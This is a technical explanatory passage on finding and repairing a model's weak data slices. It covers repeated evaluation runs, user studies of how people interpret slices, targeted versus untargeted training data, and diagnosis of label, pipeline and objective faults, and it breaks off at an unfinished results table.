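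Repeated runs help more when an engineer compares two models on the same questions, for instance to see whether a repair worked. Both models face the same easy and hard questions, so much of the data noise cancels out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 11 points for a significant result if their results aren't matched question by question. Matching lowers that to eight points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between two and four. Lift can't benefit from matching because it compares different questions inside and outside a slice.

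Repeated runs also reveal failures that happen only occasionally. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) gave two small models 5,694 prompts that test for unsafe answers. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers were unsafe 7.5% of the time whether it answered each prompt five times or 150. But the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 with five runs to 1,554 with 150. If a prompt has a 2% chance of producing an unsafe answer, five runs will miss it 90% of the time, and 150 runs 5% of the time.

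The automatic grader may have failed some of the extra prompts by mistake, because a single bad mark in 150 is enough for a prompt to count as a failure. The grader agreed with a person on only 80% of a sample of 200 answers.

These hidden failures were partly predictable. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the results of the first five runs to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. For Qwen, the 10% of prompts it rated riskiest contained 25% of the hidden failures. A simpler measure, the number of a prompt's 20 nearest neighbours that had already failed, did almost as well. Prompts that resemble known failures are therefore good candidates for more runs, even if they have passed so far.

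*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite, which is to stop repeating a question once the model's answers are consistent and spend the budget on questions where they vary. This saves money when estimating an average, but it could miss many of the prompts Broadwater and Broadwater were looking for, because the answers to those prompts looked perfectly consistent for five runs.

### What people conclude from a slice

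In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw correct conclusions from the slices that clustering methods find. They trained an image model to recognise everyday objects, without deliberately introducing any weaknesses. They then used Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, to find slices of photographs in which the model often missed an aeroplane, a train, a giraffe, skis or broccoli. As a baseline, they created slices by randomly selecting photographs the model had got wrong.

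The 15 participants were computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each looked at the top 20 photographs in each of 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced the slices. For each slice, they described the kind of photograph on which they thought the model did badly and marked the photographs that fitted their description. This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each of 60 slices.

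To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to search for photographs that matched its wording, and kept up to 40 that did. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical photographs of the same object. Of the 136 hypotheses with enough matching photographs to check, 51% were correct. The figure was 35% for the random mistakes, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant.

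Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than the random mistakes, and their hypotheses fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs, compared with nine for the random mistakes. But hypotheses that fitted more photographs weren't more likely to be correct. For Domino and PlaneSpot slices, 60% of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 photographs were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses.

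This happens because the methods look for similar photographs that the model gets wrong. Suppose there are 200 photographs of giraffes with people, and the model misses the giraffe in 40 of them, the same 20% as for giraffes in general. A method can pick out 16 of the misses and four of the successes. Everyone who sees this slice will notice the people, and the 80% error rate will seem to confirm that people are the problem. The description fits all 20 photographs, but it also fits the 156 successes that the slice leaves out.

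Participants also often interpreted the same slice differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three disagreed.

The share of correct hypotheses depended heavily on how Johnson and colleagues chose the photographs for checking. They tried three ways:

| Source of the slice | Search by description, compare with typical photographs | Search by description, compare with all photographs of the object | Search for what sets the description apart, compare with all photographs of the object |
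|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views first, and these are often easy for the model. The model recognised broccoli in 88% of the photographs that CLIP ranked as most typical, but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. Domino performed best each time, so its first place seems fairly reliable, at least for everyday objects, but the figure of 51% is much less certain.

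Later user studies haven't settled how often people read slices correctly. Chen, Zhao and Xu asked four practitioners to compare HiBug2 with its predecessor. All four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion, but the criteria didn't include whether the practitioners' conclusions were correct. In *VLSlice* (2023), participants who worked from a plain sorted list often became confident without good reason. Many labelled a slice "formal wear" when it contained only men in suits. A participant with a tool for finding counterexamples noticed the mistake, renamed the slice and made a second one for women's formal clothes.

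Even with better tools, people can be tempted to select evidence that suits them. *VISLIX* (2025) describes an expert who searched for cars in snow and then moved a slider until the slice held five false alarms and eight missed cars. The expert concluded that snow, branches and poor visibility affect the detector. That is plausible, but the published figures imply that the detector found three of only 11 cars. Even if the expert had chosen those 11 at random, the true detection rate could be from about 6% to 61%.

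### Testing the description on fresh cases

A holdout set corrects for the bias of picking the slice that looked worst, but it contains few examples of rare slices. A slice that makes up 1% of cases has about ten examples in a holdout set of 1,000. A holdout set also doesn't help if the slice's description is wrong. The most convincing test is to write down the description, then collect new cases that fit it, including the ones the model gets right.

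Whoever decides which cases fit the slice shouldn't see the model's outputs, or they may unconsciously favour the failures. The comparison cases should come from the same source and the same kind of search, because clear photographs in one group and cluttered ones in the other can create a difference by themselves.

Confirming that a suspected slice is weak takes fewer cases than searching for weak slices, because the engineer is testing a single hypothesis. Distinguishing an error rate of 40% from one of 20% with 80% power takes about 80 cases inside the slice and 80 outside it. Distinguishing 30% from 20% takes about 290 of each.

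Testing the model on cases that almost fit a slice's description shows whether the description names the right property. If a model seems to fail on men in suits, the engineer should also test it on men in T-shirts and women in suits. For the table-lookup questions, the engineer should test long chains with and without distracting rows. If the error rates are about the same, there is no point in collecting more questions with distracting rows.

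## Whether data aimed at weak slices beats untargeted data

Suppose fresh questions have confirmed that a model is weak on long chains of lookups. Training it on more long chains will probably improve it, but the same number of ordinary questions, which are usually easier to get, might have improved it just as much. Finding weak slices is much less useful if targeted data does no better than untargeted data.

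A fair test trains two copies of the same model, one on examples from the weak slices and the other on the same number of untargeted examples from the same source, with the same training settings. Both then answer fresh questions from every slice, including those where the model already did well. Comparing one model before and after training on targeted data isn't enough, because almost any extra training might have helped, if only by getting the model used to the format.

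### How much to collect for each slice

Tae and Whang (2021), in *Slice Tuner*, treat targeted data as a budgeting problem. Their program estimates how quickly a model improves on each slice as it gets more data, then recommends how many examples to collect for each. It relies on a pattern that researchers have found in many kinds of machine learning. If x is the number of training examples in a slice and y is the loss on that slice, then over a wide range

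y = bx^(−a)

Doubling the data multiplies the loss by 2^(−a), so the loss falls by 19% if a is 0.3 but by only 3% if a is 0.05.

To estimate a and b, Slice Tuner trains the model on random subsets of the data of different sizes and measures the loss on every slice each time. It then fits a curve to each slice's losses, with more weight on the larger subsets because small ones give erratic results. Each subset contains the same share of every slice, so one set of training runs serves all the slices. In tests with ten slices, this was 11 to 12 times faster than varying one slice at a time, and the final models were about as good.

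The weakest slice isn't always the best place to spend the budget. On such a curve, one more example lowers the loss by about a × y / x. Here are two invented slices:

| | Slice A | Slice B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples (x) | 1,000 | 500 |
| Loss (y) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Steepness (a) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Drop in loss from one more example | 0.00004 | 0.00024 |
| Loss after 1,000 more examples | 0.77 | 0.29 |

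Slice A has twice the loss of slice B, but an extra example helps six times as much in slice B. Slice A's curve may be flat because more examples can't remove the cause of its errors.

Spending everything on slice B would lower the average loss but widen the gap between the slices. Tae and Whang want to lower the average and narrow the gaps, so Slice Tuner chooses the amounts that minimise

Σ Lᵢ + λ × Σ max(0, Lᵢ/A − 1)

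Here Lᵢ is the loss the curve predicts for slice i after the new data is added to it, and A is the current average loss. The second part penalises any slice whose loss would still be above A, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The total cost has to match the budget, and some slices cost more than others. When Tae and Whang paid crowdworkers to find photographs of faces, finding one of an Indian woman took about 50% longer than finding one of a black man.

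In their example, two slices of equal size have losses of 5 and 3, so the overall loss is 4. They define *unfairness* as the average gap between a slice's loss and the overall loss, so unfairness starts at 1. More data would lower the first slice's loss quickly but barely change the second's, so the whole budget goes to the first. Its loss falls to 2, while the second's stays at 3. The first slice now makes up 60% of the data, so the overall loss is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The gaps are 0.4 and 0.6, so unfairness falls to 0.5.

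Real improvements are much slower than the one in the example, where the first slice grows by only half, so *a* would have to be about 2.3. In one of Tae and Whang's tests on photographs of clothing, four times as much data lowered the average loss from 0.423 to 0.300, so *a* was about 0.25.

A slice's curve can also shift when other slices gain data, because all the slices share one model. Tae and Whang trained a model to recognise race from photographs of faces, then added photographs of white men while leaving the other groups at 300 each. The loss rose for most of the other groups but fell for white women, whose photographs have the same label.

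Slice Tuner therefore collects data in rounds and refits the curves after each one. It also limits how much the ratio between the sizes of the largest and smallest slices can change in a round. Suppose two slices have 10 examples each and, based on the curves, Slice Tuner would add 10 to one and 40 to the other, raising the ratio from 1 to 2.5. If the limit on the change is 1, it adds only 5 and 20, for a ratio of 2, before refitting the curves.

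### Slice Tuner against simpler rules

Tae and Whang compared Slice Tuner with two simple rules. Equal allocation collects the same number of examples for every slice, while levelling tops up the smaller slices until all are the same size. If the slices start out equal, the two rules do the same thing. These are the results in that case, averaged over ten trials, with 300 new examples for the census data and 3,000 for the others:

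| Data | Loss before | Loss, simple rules | Loss, Slice Tuner | Unfairness before | Unfairness, simple rules | Unfairness, Slice Tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.472 | 0.355 | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.230 | 0.173 |
| Clothing and digits | 0.301 | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.147 |
| Faces | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Census | 0.263 | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

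On the clothing photographs, targeting helped far more with the gaps between slices than with average loss. The simple rules achieved 89% of Slice Tuner's improvement in loss, so most of the drop came from having more data. But Slice Tuner reduced unfairness by about twice as much as they did.

Loss falls slowly as data is added, so closing even a small gap in loss can take a lot of data. On the clothing and digit datasets, the simple rules needed 15% to 100% more data to match Slice Tuner's loss.

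Slice Tuner also had the lowest loss when the slices started at different sizes, though one of the simple rules often came close. In a set-up designed to make levelling do badly, the loss on clothing was 0.330 with levelling, 0.322 with equal allocation and 0.318 with Slice Tuner. An engineer may not know in advance which simple rule will do well, so a method that is never far behind has some value. Slice Tuner did best even when each type of clothing started with only 30 examples and the curves were very noisy.

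However, narrowing the gaps can worsen a model's average performance. When Tae and Whang raised λ from 0 to 10 on the clothing photographs, unfairness fell from 0.160 to 0.112, but the average loss rose from 0.284 to 0.317. With λ at 10, five of the ten types of clothing received no new examples.

### Writing questions for weak skills

Engineers can have a stronger language model write the training examples. Zeng and colleagues tested whether EvalTree's list of weak skills works better as instructions for that model than a general description of the subject.

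Zeng and colleagues began with Llama 3.1 8B and nine mathematical skills on which its accuracy was significantly below 40%. For the targeted set, GPT-4o mini wrote 128 questions, each for a skill picked at random from the nine, after seeing five existing questions that needed that skill. For the untargeted set, it wrote 128 questions from a general description of the mathematics in the benchmark and five existing questions of any kind. It also wrote the answers for both sets. Zeng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama on each set and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

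On MATH, the accuracy gain from EvalTree's data was 2.5 times the gain from the untargeted data. Zeng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the programming model DeepSeek-Coder-Base 6.7B and five weak skills from DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. EvalTree's data gave the largest gain there too.

Zeng and colleagues also tried lists of the same length from TextDiff and QualEval. These lists name specific skills too, but the models improved less. That suggests the choice of skills matters, although more specific instructions might produce better questions whether or not the skills are weak.

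EvalTree also tests models trained on questions taken directly from the part of the benchmark it had analysed. According to the paper, this isn't a fair comparison, because those questions match the test in style and mix of topics. Even so, EvalTree's data did slightly better, which is more impressive than beating data based on a general description.

The experiment used only about 14 examples for each weak mathematical skill, and Zeng and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They also tested the models on the same benchmarks where they had found the weaknesses, so the results don't show whether the gains carry over to other kinds of question.

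Gupta and colleagues tested that with CRAFT. They used about 1,000 examples for each model and 13 benchmarks that had played no part in finding the weaknesses. The weaknesses came from long answers about law and finance, while the final tests used formats such as multiple choice, classification and numerical answers. CRAFT's and EvalTree's examples targeted the weak skills that each method had found, while the random set started from questions drawn evenly from the whole subject. The teacher model and training settings were the same for all three. These are the average scores:

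| Model and subject | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, law | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, law | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, law | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

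CRAFT beat random selection in all eight settings, by an average of 3.1 points. EvalTree beat random selection by only 0.7 points on average and did worse than it in three settings: Qwen3-8B on finance, Gemma on law and Llama on finance. The benefit of targeting weak slices therefore depended on how the researchers had found and described the weaknesses.

CRAFT's lead may not come entirely from targeting weaknesses either. CRAFT gave its question writer descriptions of the skill and of neighbouring skills to discourage overlap, while the random set had no such structure. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the value of the skill tree from the value of targeting its weak parts. Better-organised questions might have helped even with skills chosen at random.

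### How much of the difference is chance

On finance, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 45.1 ± 1.9 with CRAFT and 44.1 ± 1.1 with random data. Gupta and colleagues got the error bands on the published scores by having each trained model answer the test questions several times, so the bands cover the variation from one set of answers to the next. They don't cover the variation from generating another 1,000 examples or training the model again, which could easily be larger.

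Gupta and colleagues' comparison of CRAFT's flexible search with two fixed levels of the skill tree gives a rough idea of the variation, because it produced a second set of averages for the flexible search:

| Model and subject | Random | Finest level | Level above | Flexible, this test | Flexible, main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, law | 49.9 | 49.0 | 47.8 | 50.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, finance | 37.6 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 46.0 |
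| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 46.9 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 50.3 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 36.6 | 42.9 | 42.3 | 43.1 | 42.5 |

The last two columns should measure the same thing, but they differ by 0.6 to 2.6 points, and Gupta and colleagues don't explain why. If the numbers come from separate training runs, chance can move an average by more than CRAFT's lead over random selection in half of the main test's settings. The larger leads, such as 8.4 points for Qwen3-4B on finance, are harder to attribute to chance. CRAFT was also ahead in all eight comparisons, which would happen 0.4% of the time if each were a coin toss, although comparisons that share benchmarks aren't fully independent.

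The middle columns suggest that targeting at the wrong level of detail can be worse than not targeting. On law, both fixed levels did worse than random selection for both models. At the finest level, the gap for Qwen3-4B is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap for Llama is 6.8 points. On finance, both fixed levels clearly beat random selection.

### Choosing what to target

A model can fail a question because of a skill that has little to do with the question's topic. In one example from He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, a model handled the geometry of an ellipse correctly, then made a mistake in solving the final equation. A search for similar questions led to another question about ellipses. He and colleagues' method led to one about solving equations. It works in three steps:

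1. The model answers 1,000 MATH questions, and a second model scores every step of its solutions to pick out the questions it found difficult.
2. GPT-4o mini reads the solutions to those questions and names the skills that the model failed to apply.
3. One version of the method selects existing training questions that need the missing skills, with more for the skills that were missing most often. The other has GPT-4o mini write new questions for them.

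He and colleagues compared both versions with several other ways of choosing 9,500 training examples. These are the accuracies on 4,000 other MATH questions:

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 44.0% | 55.8% |
| untargeted | 45.2% | 56.6% |
| the hardest questions | 45.6% | 56.7% |
| existing questions similar to the difficult ones | 46.0% | 57.5% |
| new questions similar to the difficult ones | 48.8% | 56.4% |
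| existing questions on missing skills | 51.5% | 58.4% |
| new questions on missing skills | 50.2% | 59.4% |

The untargeted examples and the existing questions on missing skills came from the same pool, so comparing them comes closest to a fair test. Targeting beat untargeted data by 6.3 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen. Llama's gain is far larger than chance variation in the test questions would explain. Qwen's is less certain, since each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The published table lists one score per method without error bars, so again we can't tell how much the results would change with another training run.

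Both models had already trained extensively on mathematics, and untargeted data barely helped them. Targeting probably helps most with models like these, because most examples in an ordinary mix cover things they can already do.

He and colleagues then trained the models further with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards correct answers. Llama kept most of the benefit of targeted data, finishing at 52.2% if it had first trained on existing questions for its missing skills, compared with 47.4% after untargeted data. Qwen kept little of the benefit, finishing at 62.8% after the targeted questions, 61.0% after untargeted data, and 61.6% with reinforcement learning alone.

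Weak areas can also contain questions that are too hard to learn from. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five small models write training questions for themselves over several rounds, while a stronger model checked the answers. They kept only questions of medium difficulty, which they identified by having the model answer each one several times. They expect a model to learn little from a question if its answers all mean the same thing, because it either knows the answer or is confidently wrong, or if its answers vary widely in meaning, because the question is probably too hard for it.

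Luo and colleagues compared average scores on four reasoning benchmarks. Models that wrote questions without targeting scored about 0.7 points lower than models trained only on human-written data. Aiming the questions at weak skills made up that difference but added almost nothing more. The full method, which also varies the questions and filters them by difficulty, gained another 0.8 points. Targeting was still essential to it. When they removed targeting for Llama-3-8B, the average fell from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below the score before any training.

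*IndustryLLM* (2026), a report from a team at Alibaba, describes a larger experiment with a much smaller benefit. The team was building a model to help companies buy industrial parts and materials. A small test version, with 2 billion parameters, answered each candidate question eight times, and another model graded the answers from 0 to 5. The team dropped the best and worst grades, and a low average marked the question as a weakness. They then trained three copies of the small model with the same amount of text and tested them on 5,000 other questions:

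| Training data | Average grade |
|---|---|
| documents only | 2.159 |
| documents and 25,000 evenly sampled questions | 2.206 |
| documents and 25,000 questions on weaknesses | 2.217 |

About four fifths of the improvement came from training on questions and answers of any kind. On 51.6% of the test questions, the copy trained on targeted data gave the correct answer a higher probability than the copy trained on evenly sampled data did. The team calls this margin modest. It is slightly larger than luck in the choice of questions would usually produce, but the comparison covers only one trained copy of each kind.

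One likely reason is that these weaknesses were individual questions about facts. Practice at solving equations helps a model with many other problems, but learning one component's tolerance does little to help it with another's. If so, targeted data should help most when the examples in the weak slice depend on a shared skill that the model can reuse.

### What targeted data costs the other slices

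An average can hide large losses elsewhere. Qwen3-8B's average on finance was one point higher with CRAFT's data than with random data, but the separate benchmarks moved much further:

| What the model has to do | Random | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| answer questions about company filings (FinanceBench) | 21.8 | 12.7 |
| answer questions about tables and text (TAT-QA) | 48.8 | 36.5 |
| calculate across several linked questions (ConvFinQA) | 32.3 | 35.1 |
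| classify statements about monetary policy (FOMC) | 52.1 | 59.9 |
| identify environmental, social and governance topics (MLESG) | 38.0 | 44.0 |
| judge the sentiment of financial text (FiQA-SA) | 71.8 | 82.1 |

A company that wants to analyse filings should prefer the random data here, even though its average score is lower. Gupta and colleagues don't report how the models scored before training, so it isn't clear whether CRAFT's data damaged the model's ability to read filings or the random data improved it. The other three models showed the opposite pattern on TAT-QA, scoring 5 to 15 points higher with CRAFT's data than with random data.

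Even a small loss on the other slices can cancel the benefit of targeting. Suppose a weak slice holds 10% of the cases and targeted data raises accuracy on it by ten points. Overall accuracy rises by one point if nothing else changes, but a fall of about 1.1 points on the other 90% cancels that gain. A fall of that size is hard to detect when the other cases are divided into many small slices. An engineer may still accept the trade if errors in the weak slice are dangerous.

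Untargeted data can also do harm. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on the ordinary MATH training set, its accuracy on MATH fell from 55.8% to 50.0%. Luo and colleagues found that training Llama-3-8B on its own untargeted questions improved some skills that were already strong, such as problems about money, but worsened some weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. They call this a "polarization of competence", and it gives engineers a reason to target weak skills besides raising the average.

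He et al. looked for side effects on individual skills in Llama 3.2 1B. Training on missing skills raised accuracy on nearly all of the ten skills the model most often lacked, by more than ten points on five of them. Some of the other training sets made the model worse at algebraic manipulation and modular arithmetic. But the analysis covers only those ten skills, so it doesn't show whether targeting made the model worse at its strongest ones.

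Mixing in general data is a common precaution. The Alibaba team trained its full-size model on 60% general text and 40% industrial text during the main phase, then raised the general share to 80% at the end.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these experiments separates the benefit of choosing weak slices from the benefit of organising the data into slices at all. A better experiment would divide the same number of examples in three ways:

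| Training data | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| examples for the weakest slices | whether targeting works |
| examples for slices chosen at random, with equally detailed descriptions | whether weak slices are better targets than any others |
| examples sampled evenly from everything | whether dividing the data into slices helps at all |

The researchers should use the same model to write all the examples and run the same tests on the untrained model. They would also have to repeat both the data generation and the training many times. If scores typically vary by two points from one run to the next, detecting a true difference of two points with 80% power takes about 16 runs for each kind of data, or 48 in all. This is feasible with a small model and 1,000 examples per run.

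The advantage of targeting may also shrink as the budget grows. If Slice Tuner's curves are right, the first examples added to a weak slice help the most. The published experiments can't test this, because those with 128, 1,000 and 25,000 examples also differ in their models, subjects and methods. Repeating the same comparison with several budgets would show when an engineer can stop targeting weak slices and collect more data of every kind.

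## Whether more data is the right repair

More data for a weak slice can help only if the model does badly there because it has learned from too few good examples. A slice shows where the model fails, but the same error rate can have different causes. Godfrey and colleagues name two: a shortage of training data and errors in that data. The cause can also be another part of the system, how training weighs mistakes, or the test itself.

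### One weak slice, five causes

Suppose a company's software sorts photographs of receipts into expense categories. A text reader turns each photograph into text, and a classifier uses the text to pick a category, such as meals or travel. On fresh cases, the software is wrong about 40% of handwritten receipts and 10% of printed ones. Here are five possible explanations:

| Cause | What has gone wrong | How to check |
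|---|---|---|
| too few examples | the training data has only 200 handwritten receipts | train on 50, 100 and 200 of them and see whether the error rate is still falling |
| wrong labels | staff filed many handwritten taxi receipts under meals | have someone label a random sample again without seeing the old labels |
| a faulty earlier component | the text reader misreads handwriting | type out the text by hand and give it to the classifier |
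| a poor training objective | handwritten receipts are so rare that errors on them barely affect the average loss | retrain on the same data with more weight on them |
| a faulty test | the answer key has the wrong category for many handwritten receipts | have an accountant grade the answers again without seeing the original grades |

The engineer should check the test first, because most of the other checks depend on it to measure improvement. The accountant should also regrade answers marked correct, since a faulty answer key can hide errors too.

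If the error rate falls from 50% to 45% to 40% each time the number of handwritten receipts doubles, adding more will probably help. If it stays at 40% throughout, adding more probably won't help, but the flat curve doesn't show which of the other causes is responsible.

The classifier's accuracy on its own training receipts is another clue. If it gets nearly all the handwritten training receipts right but 40% of new handwritten ones wrong, it may have memorised the training receipts, and it is reasonable to try adding more examples. If it gets many of the handwritten training receipts wrong too, the labels may contradict each other, the text may be garbled, or the training may give these receipts too little weight. This isn't conclusive, because a large network can also memorise wrong labels.

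### Faults in the training data

Relabelling a sample of handwritten receipts won't help if the wrong labels are somewhere else in the training data. Godfrey and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The training data lists household income instead of personal income for federal government workers, most of whom are men. As a result, the model predicts high incomes for men too often. Adding more records of women wouldn't correct the incomes listed for the government workers.

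*Training-set slicing* looks for such faults by removing one slice of the training data at a time and measuring how the model's test results change. Suppose the model predicts a high income for 30% of men and 10% of women, a gap d of 20 points. Without the male government workers in its training data, it predicts a high income for 22% of men and 10% of women, a gap d′ of 12 points. That slice therefore contributes d − d′, or eight points, to the original gap.

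*Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes GOPHER, a program that searches for slices with large contributions. It divides a slice's contribution by the original gap to get the slice's *causal responsibility*, which here is 8/20, or 40%. It then divides by the slice's share of the training data, because deleting half the data to close a gap explains very little. If the government workers make up 5% of the data, their score is 0.4/0.05 = 8. A slice with 60% responsibility that makes up half the data would score only 1.2.

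Retraining the model for every slice would take too long, so GOPHER estimates what would happen. When training ends, the pulls of all the training cases on the model's settings cancel out. If a slice disappears, the settings shift until the remaining pulls cancel. The simplest estimate of that shift is

shift ≈ H⁻¹ × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / n

where n is the number of training cases, m is the number in the slice, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for case i, which measures its pull. H describes how sharply the average loss curves around the current settings. A sharper curve means a smaller shift.

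For example, a model might have a single setting and predict the average salary for everyone. If its loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and each gᵢ is the average minus that person's salary. If 1,000 people have an average salary of $50,000, and 100 of them are government workers with a recorded average of $90,000, the formula estimates that removing the government workers lowers the prediction by 100 × $40,000/1,000, or $4,000. The true figure is $4,444. The error grows with the size of the slice, and for a slice with half the data, the estimate would be half the true shift. GOPHER can also use a more elaborate formula that accounts for the slice's size and the way its cases act together. In this example, that formula gives the true figure of $4,444.

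GOPHER needs a model whose loss changes smoothly with its settings, which rules out random forests, a common method that combines many decision trees. *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2025) introduces FUME, which works on random forests. It uses a kind of random forest that stores counts at every branching point. When FUME removes a slice, it updates the counts and rebuilds only the branches where a different question would now split the data better. Its estimates were accurate for slices with less than 5% of the training data, but off by up to 25% for slices with 5% to 15%.

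Both programs search combinations of recorded attributes, much like Slice Finder and SliceLine. But they can't use SliceLine's guarantee, because removing a narrow slice can change the gap more than removing the wider slice that contains it. Instead, they stop pursuing a combination if it contributes less than one of the simpler slices it came from. This saves time but could miss a real fault.

Godfrey and colleagues use the government salaries as a hypothetical example, but Pradhan and colleagues report the fault in real census data. They found that husbands who worked for the federal government for less than 40 hours a week were a major source of the model's bias, and attribute this to records that gave household income.

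A large contribution doesn't prove that the records are wrong. Removing well-paid men could narrow the gap even if every salary were correct, and Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that a slice may reflect historical bias instead of an error. Someone still has to check the records against their original source. If they are wrong, correcting them is usually better than deleting them, because deletion also discards any correct values. GOPHER can suggest which columns to inspect by searching for the change to the slice's attributes that would most reduce the bias.

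The same approach works for the receipts if the error rate on handwritten receipts replaces the gap between men and women. It could show, for instance, that mislabelled printed taxi receipts cause many of the errors on handwritten ones.

### Faults in an earlier component

Typing out the receipts by hand simulates a perfect text reader without anyone having to build one. Nushi and colleagues (2017) simulated fixes to the parts of an image-captioning system in a similar way. Suppose the engineer tries this on 100 handwritten receipts, 40 of which the software got wrong, and also tries a classifier trained on corrected labels:

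| Change | Errors left | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 0 |
| typed text | 16 | 24 |
| corrected labels | 34 | 6 |
| both | 6 | 34 |

The two changes remove a total of 30 errors when the engineer tries them separately, but 34 together, because four receipts had both problems and needed both changes. Here the text reader is the first thing to fix. If the engineer had collected another 1,000 handwritten receipts instead, the classifier would have learned from more garbled text.

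Improving one component can also make the whole system worse at first. If the text reader always turns "taxi" into "tax1", the classifier may have learned that "tax1" means travel. After the reader is fixed, the classifier may misclassify "taxi" until the engineer retrains it.

Engineers can use a similar test on a language-model agent, which works through a task in many steps. They correct one step in the record of a failed run and let the agent continue from there. If the agent succeeds much more often from the corrected step than from the original one, the original step probably contributed to the failure. They need to run each version several times, because an agent sometimes recovers from a mistake by luck.

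These tests are practical for a few hundred cases but not for a product's daily traffic. A machine-learning component can fail silently, for instance by passing on corrupt or outdated values, while the software keeps making predictions. In *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Shankar and Parameswaran (2022) propose recording each component's inputs and outputs so that engineers can trace where something changed, which they call *observability*.

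It can take a while to notice such a failure because the correct answers often arrive late. Shankar and Parameswaran use the example of a model that predicts whether a New York taxi passenger will tip more than 20%. Suppose its accuracy during training was 80% in the Financial District and 50% in Midtown, and that it has just made 100 predictions for the first and 500 for the second. Without any correct answers, an engineer can estimate its current accuracy as

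(100 × 80% + 500 × 50%) / 600 = 55%

This estimate picks up changes in the mix of rides, such as more rides near Times Square on New Year's Eve, but it assumes that accuracy within each area stays the same. It would miss a drop in accuracy caused by a recession in which passengers everywhere tip less, or by a component that starts reporting the wrong distances. After a recession starts, the old training data is out of date and the model needs recent rides of every kind. If the distances are wrong, the component needs to be fixed instead.

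Engineers can also monitor every input for unusual changes, but Shankar and Parameswaran warn that this raises too many alarms when a system has thousands of inputs. They present their own proposals as preliminary. Even with good records, engineers often don't know which fault to repair first, and simulating fixes, as with the typed receipts, is a good way to find out.

### Changing what the training rewards

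Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can sacrifice a small slice for a slight improvement on a large one. *Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, instead minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ

Here Lₖ is the average loss in group k. During training, the method gives more weight to the groups with higher losses.

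Suppose that 5% of the receipts are handwritten, and that the same training data could produce either of two classifiers:

| Classifier | Error rate, printed | Error rate, handwritten | Error rate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 11.5% |
| B | 12% | 20% | 12.4% |

If losses follow the same pattern as error rates, ordinary training selects A and group DRO selects B. This is the best case for group DRO, which halves the errors on handwritten receipts without any new data but raises the error rate on printed ones by two percentage points. Engineers can also give the model extra capacity for a slice, as Overton does, or adjust its predictions afterwards with multicalibration.

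Group DRO won't help much if the classifier already gets every training receipt right, because then no group has a high loss to reduce. It can also do harm if the labels are wrong. The loss on a slice with contradictory labels stays high, so the method keeps giving more weight to bad data.

Simply showing a model its rare cases more often can also backfire, as it did with Amazon's voice assistant. Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, provide more evidence, along with a method that finds its own slices and then writes new examples for them. AIA² works in repeated rounds:

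1. It trains a model, then groups training texts that have similar meanings and get similar predictions.
2. It compares the mix of labels in each group with the mix in the whole dataset. If 30% of all posts about disasters report damage but only 10% of those in one group do, that group is short of damage reports.
3. It takes the texts with the scarce label on which the model has the highest loss, and a language model rewrites them. AIA² keeps the rewrites that differ most from the original while getting a similar prediction.
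4. It adds these to the training data and starts again.

Rao and colleagues tested AIA² on three classification tasks and two tasks that involve finding names in text. They scored each model on the recorded group where it did worst, such as posts about one particular disaster. The first three rows show accuracy and the last two show F1:

| Data | Focal loss | Group DRO | AIA² with plain copies | AIA² |
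|---|---|---|---|---|
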